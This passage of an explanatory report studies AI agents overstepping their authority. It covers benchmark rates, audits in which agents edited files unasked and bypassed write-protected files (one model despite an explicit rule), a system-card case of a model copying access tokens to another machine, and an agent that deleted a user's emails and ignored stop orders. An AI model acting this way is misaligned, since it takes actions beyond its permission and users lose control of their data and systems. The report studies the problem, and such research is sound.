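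More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped, which they did in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This fits REVOIR's finding that extra reasoning didn't make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. The agents also didn't clearly hold back when overstepping would do direct harm. They overstepped in 17.9% of those runs and 20.8% of matched runs without direct harm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

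Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. The difference appeared in all four models, but it is only an association. A more careful agent might both ask more and overstep less. Asking could help in this test because the simulated user refused every proposal that exceeded the agent's authority. But even if asking caused the whole difference, having every agent ask would have lowered the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%. An agent that asks about one step can still overstep by taking another without permission.

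Clear limits seem to help more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases without this statement and in none with it. Much overstepping therefore seems to happen when agents have to guess at unstated limits, which is when a question would be useful.

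*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) brings together several AI developers' reports of similar behaviour in their own models. Moonshot AI describes "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3 model, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports rare attempts to get around restrictions to complete a task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes cases in which the model went beyond the user's authorisation to keep a task running. In one case, the user had asked only to keep a job alive, and the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

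Anthropic and OpenAI found such cases by monitoring their own internal use, and outsiders can't examine those records. Lim and Neo therefore took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each off partway, and had a language model continue as the user. In one test, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31.

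Some of these edits were trivial. A human reviewer checked a sample of the flagged cases and, not counting changes to comments or documentation, judged only about 55% to be oversteps. Across all of Lim and Neo's tests, about seven runs in ten received the lowest possible score for overreach. But in one serious case, Kimi K3 considered whether the user wanted an explanation or a change to the code, then made the change when it could have settled the matter with one question.

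In another test, agents had to add a feature that required editing a write-protected file. Without an explicit rule about protected files, all three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 cases out of 100. When the project's instructions said that agents must not change such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro always obeyed, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13 cases. A question would not have been useful in those cases, because the rule was already clear and Kimi K3 failed to obey it.

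### An instruction that the agent lost

A well-known case from February 2026 can look like a failure to ask, but it has a different cause. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, to archive old email. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, Yue told it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting the emails and kept going after Yue twice ordered it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down.

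Yue had clearly told the agent to make suggestions first and to take no action, including deletion, without approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. If that version leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the agent continues the task without that limit.

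Being better at recognizing when an instruction is uncertain might not have helped the agent, because the remaining text may have looked complete. A rule to confirm before deleting anything would have helped, as long as it didn't disappear too. Such a rule is safest outside the conversation, for example in an email permission that lets the agent read and label messages but not delete them.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the problem did not appear when Yue first tried the agent on a smaller "toy" inbox, where it worked well enough to earn her trust. She believes the real inbox triggered compaction because it held much more data.
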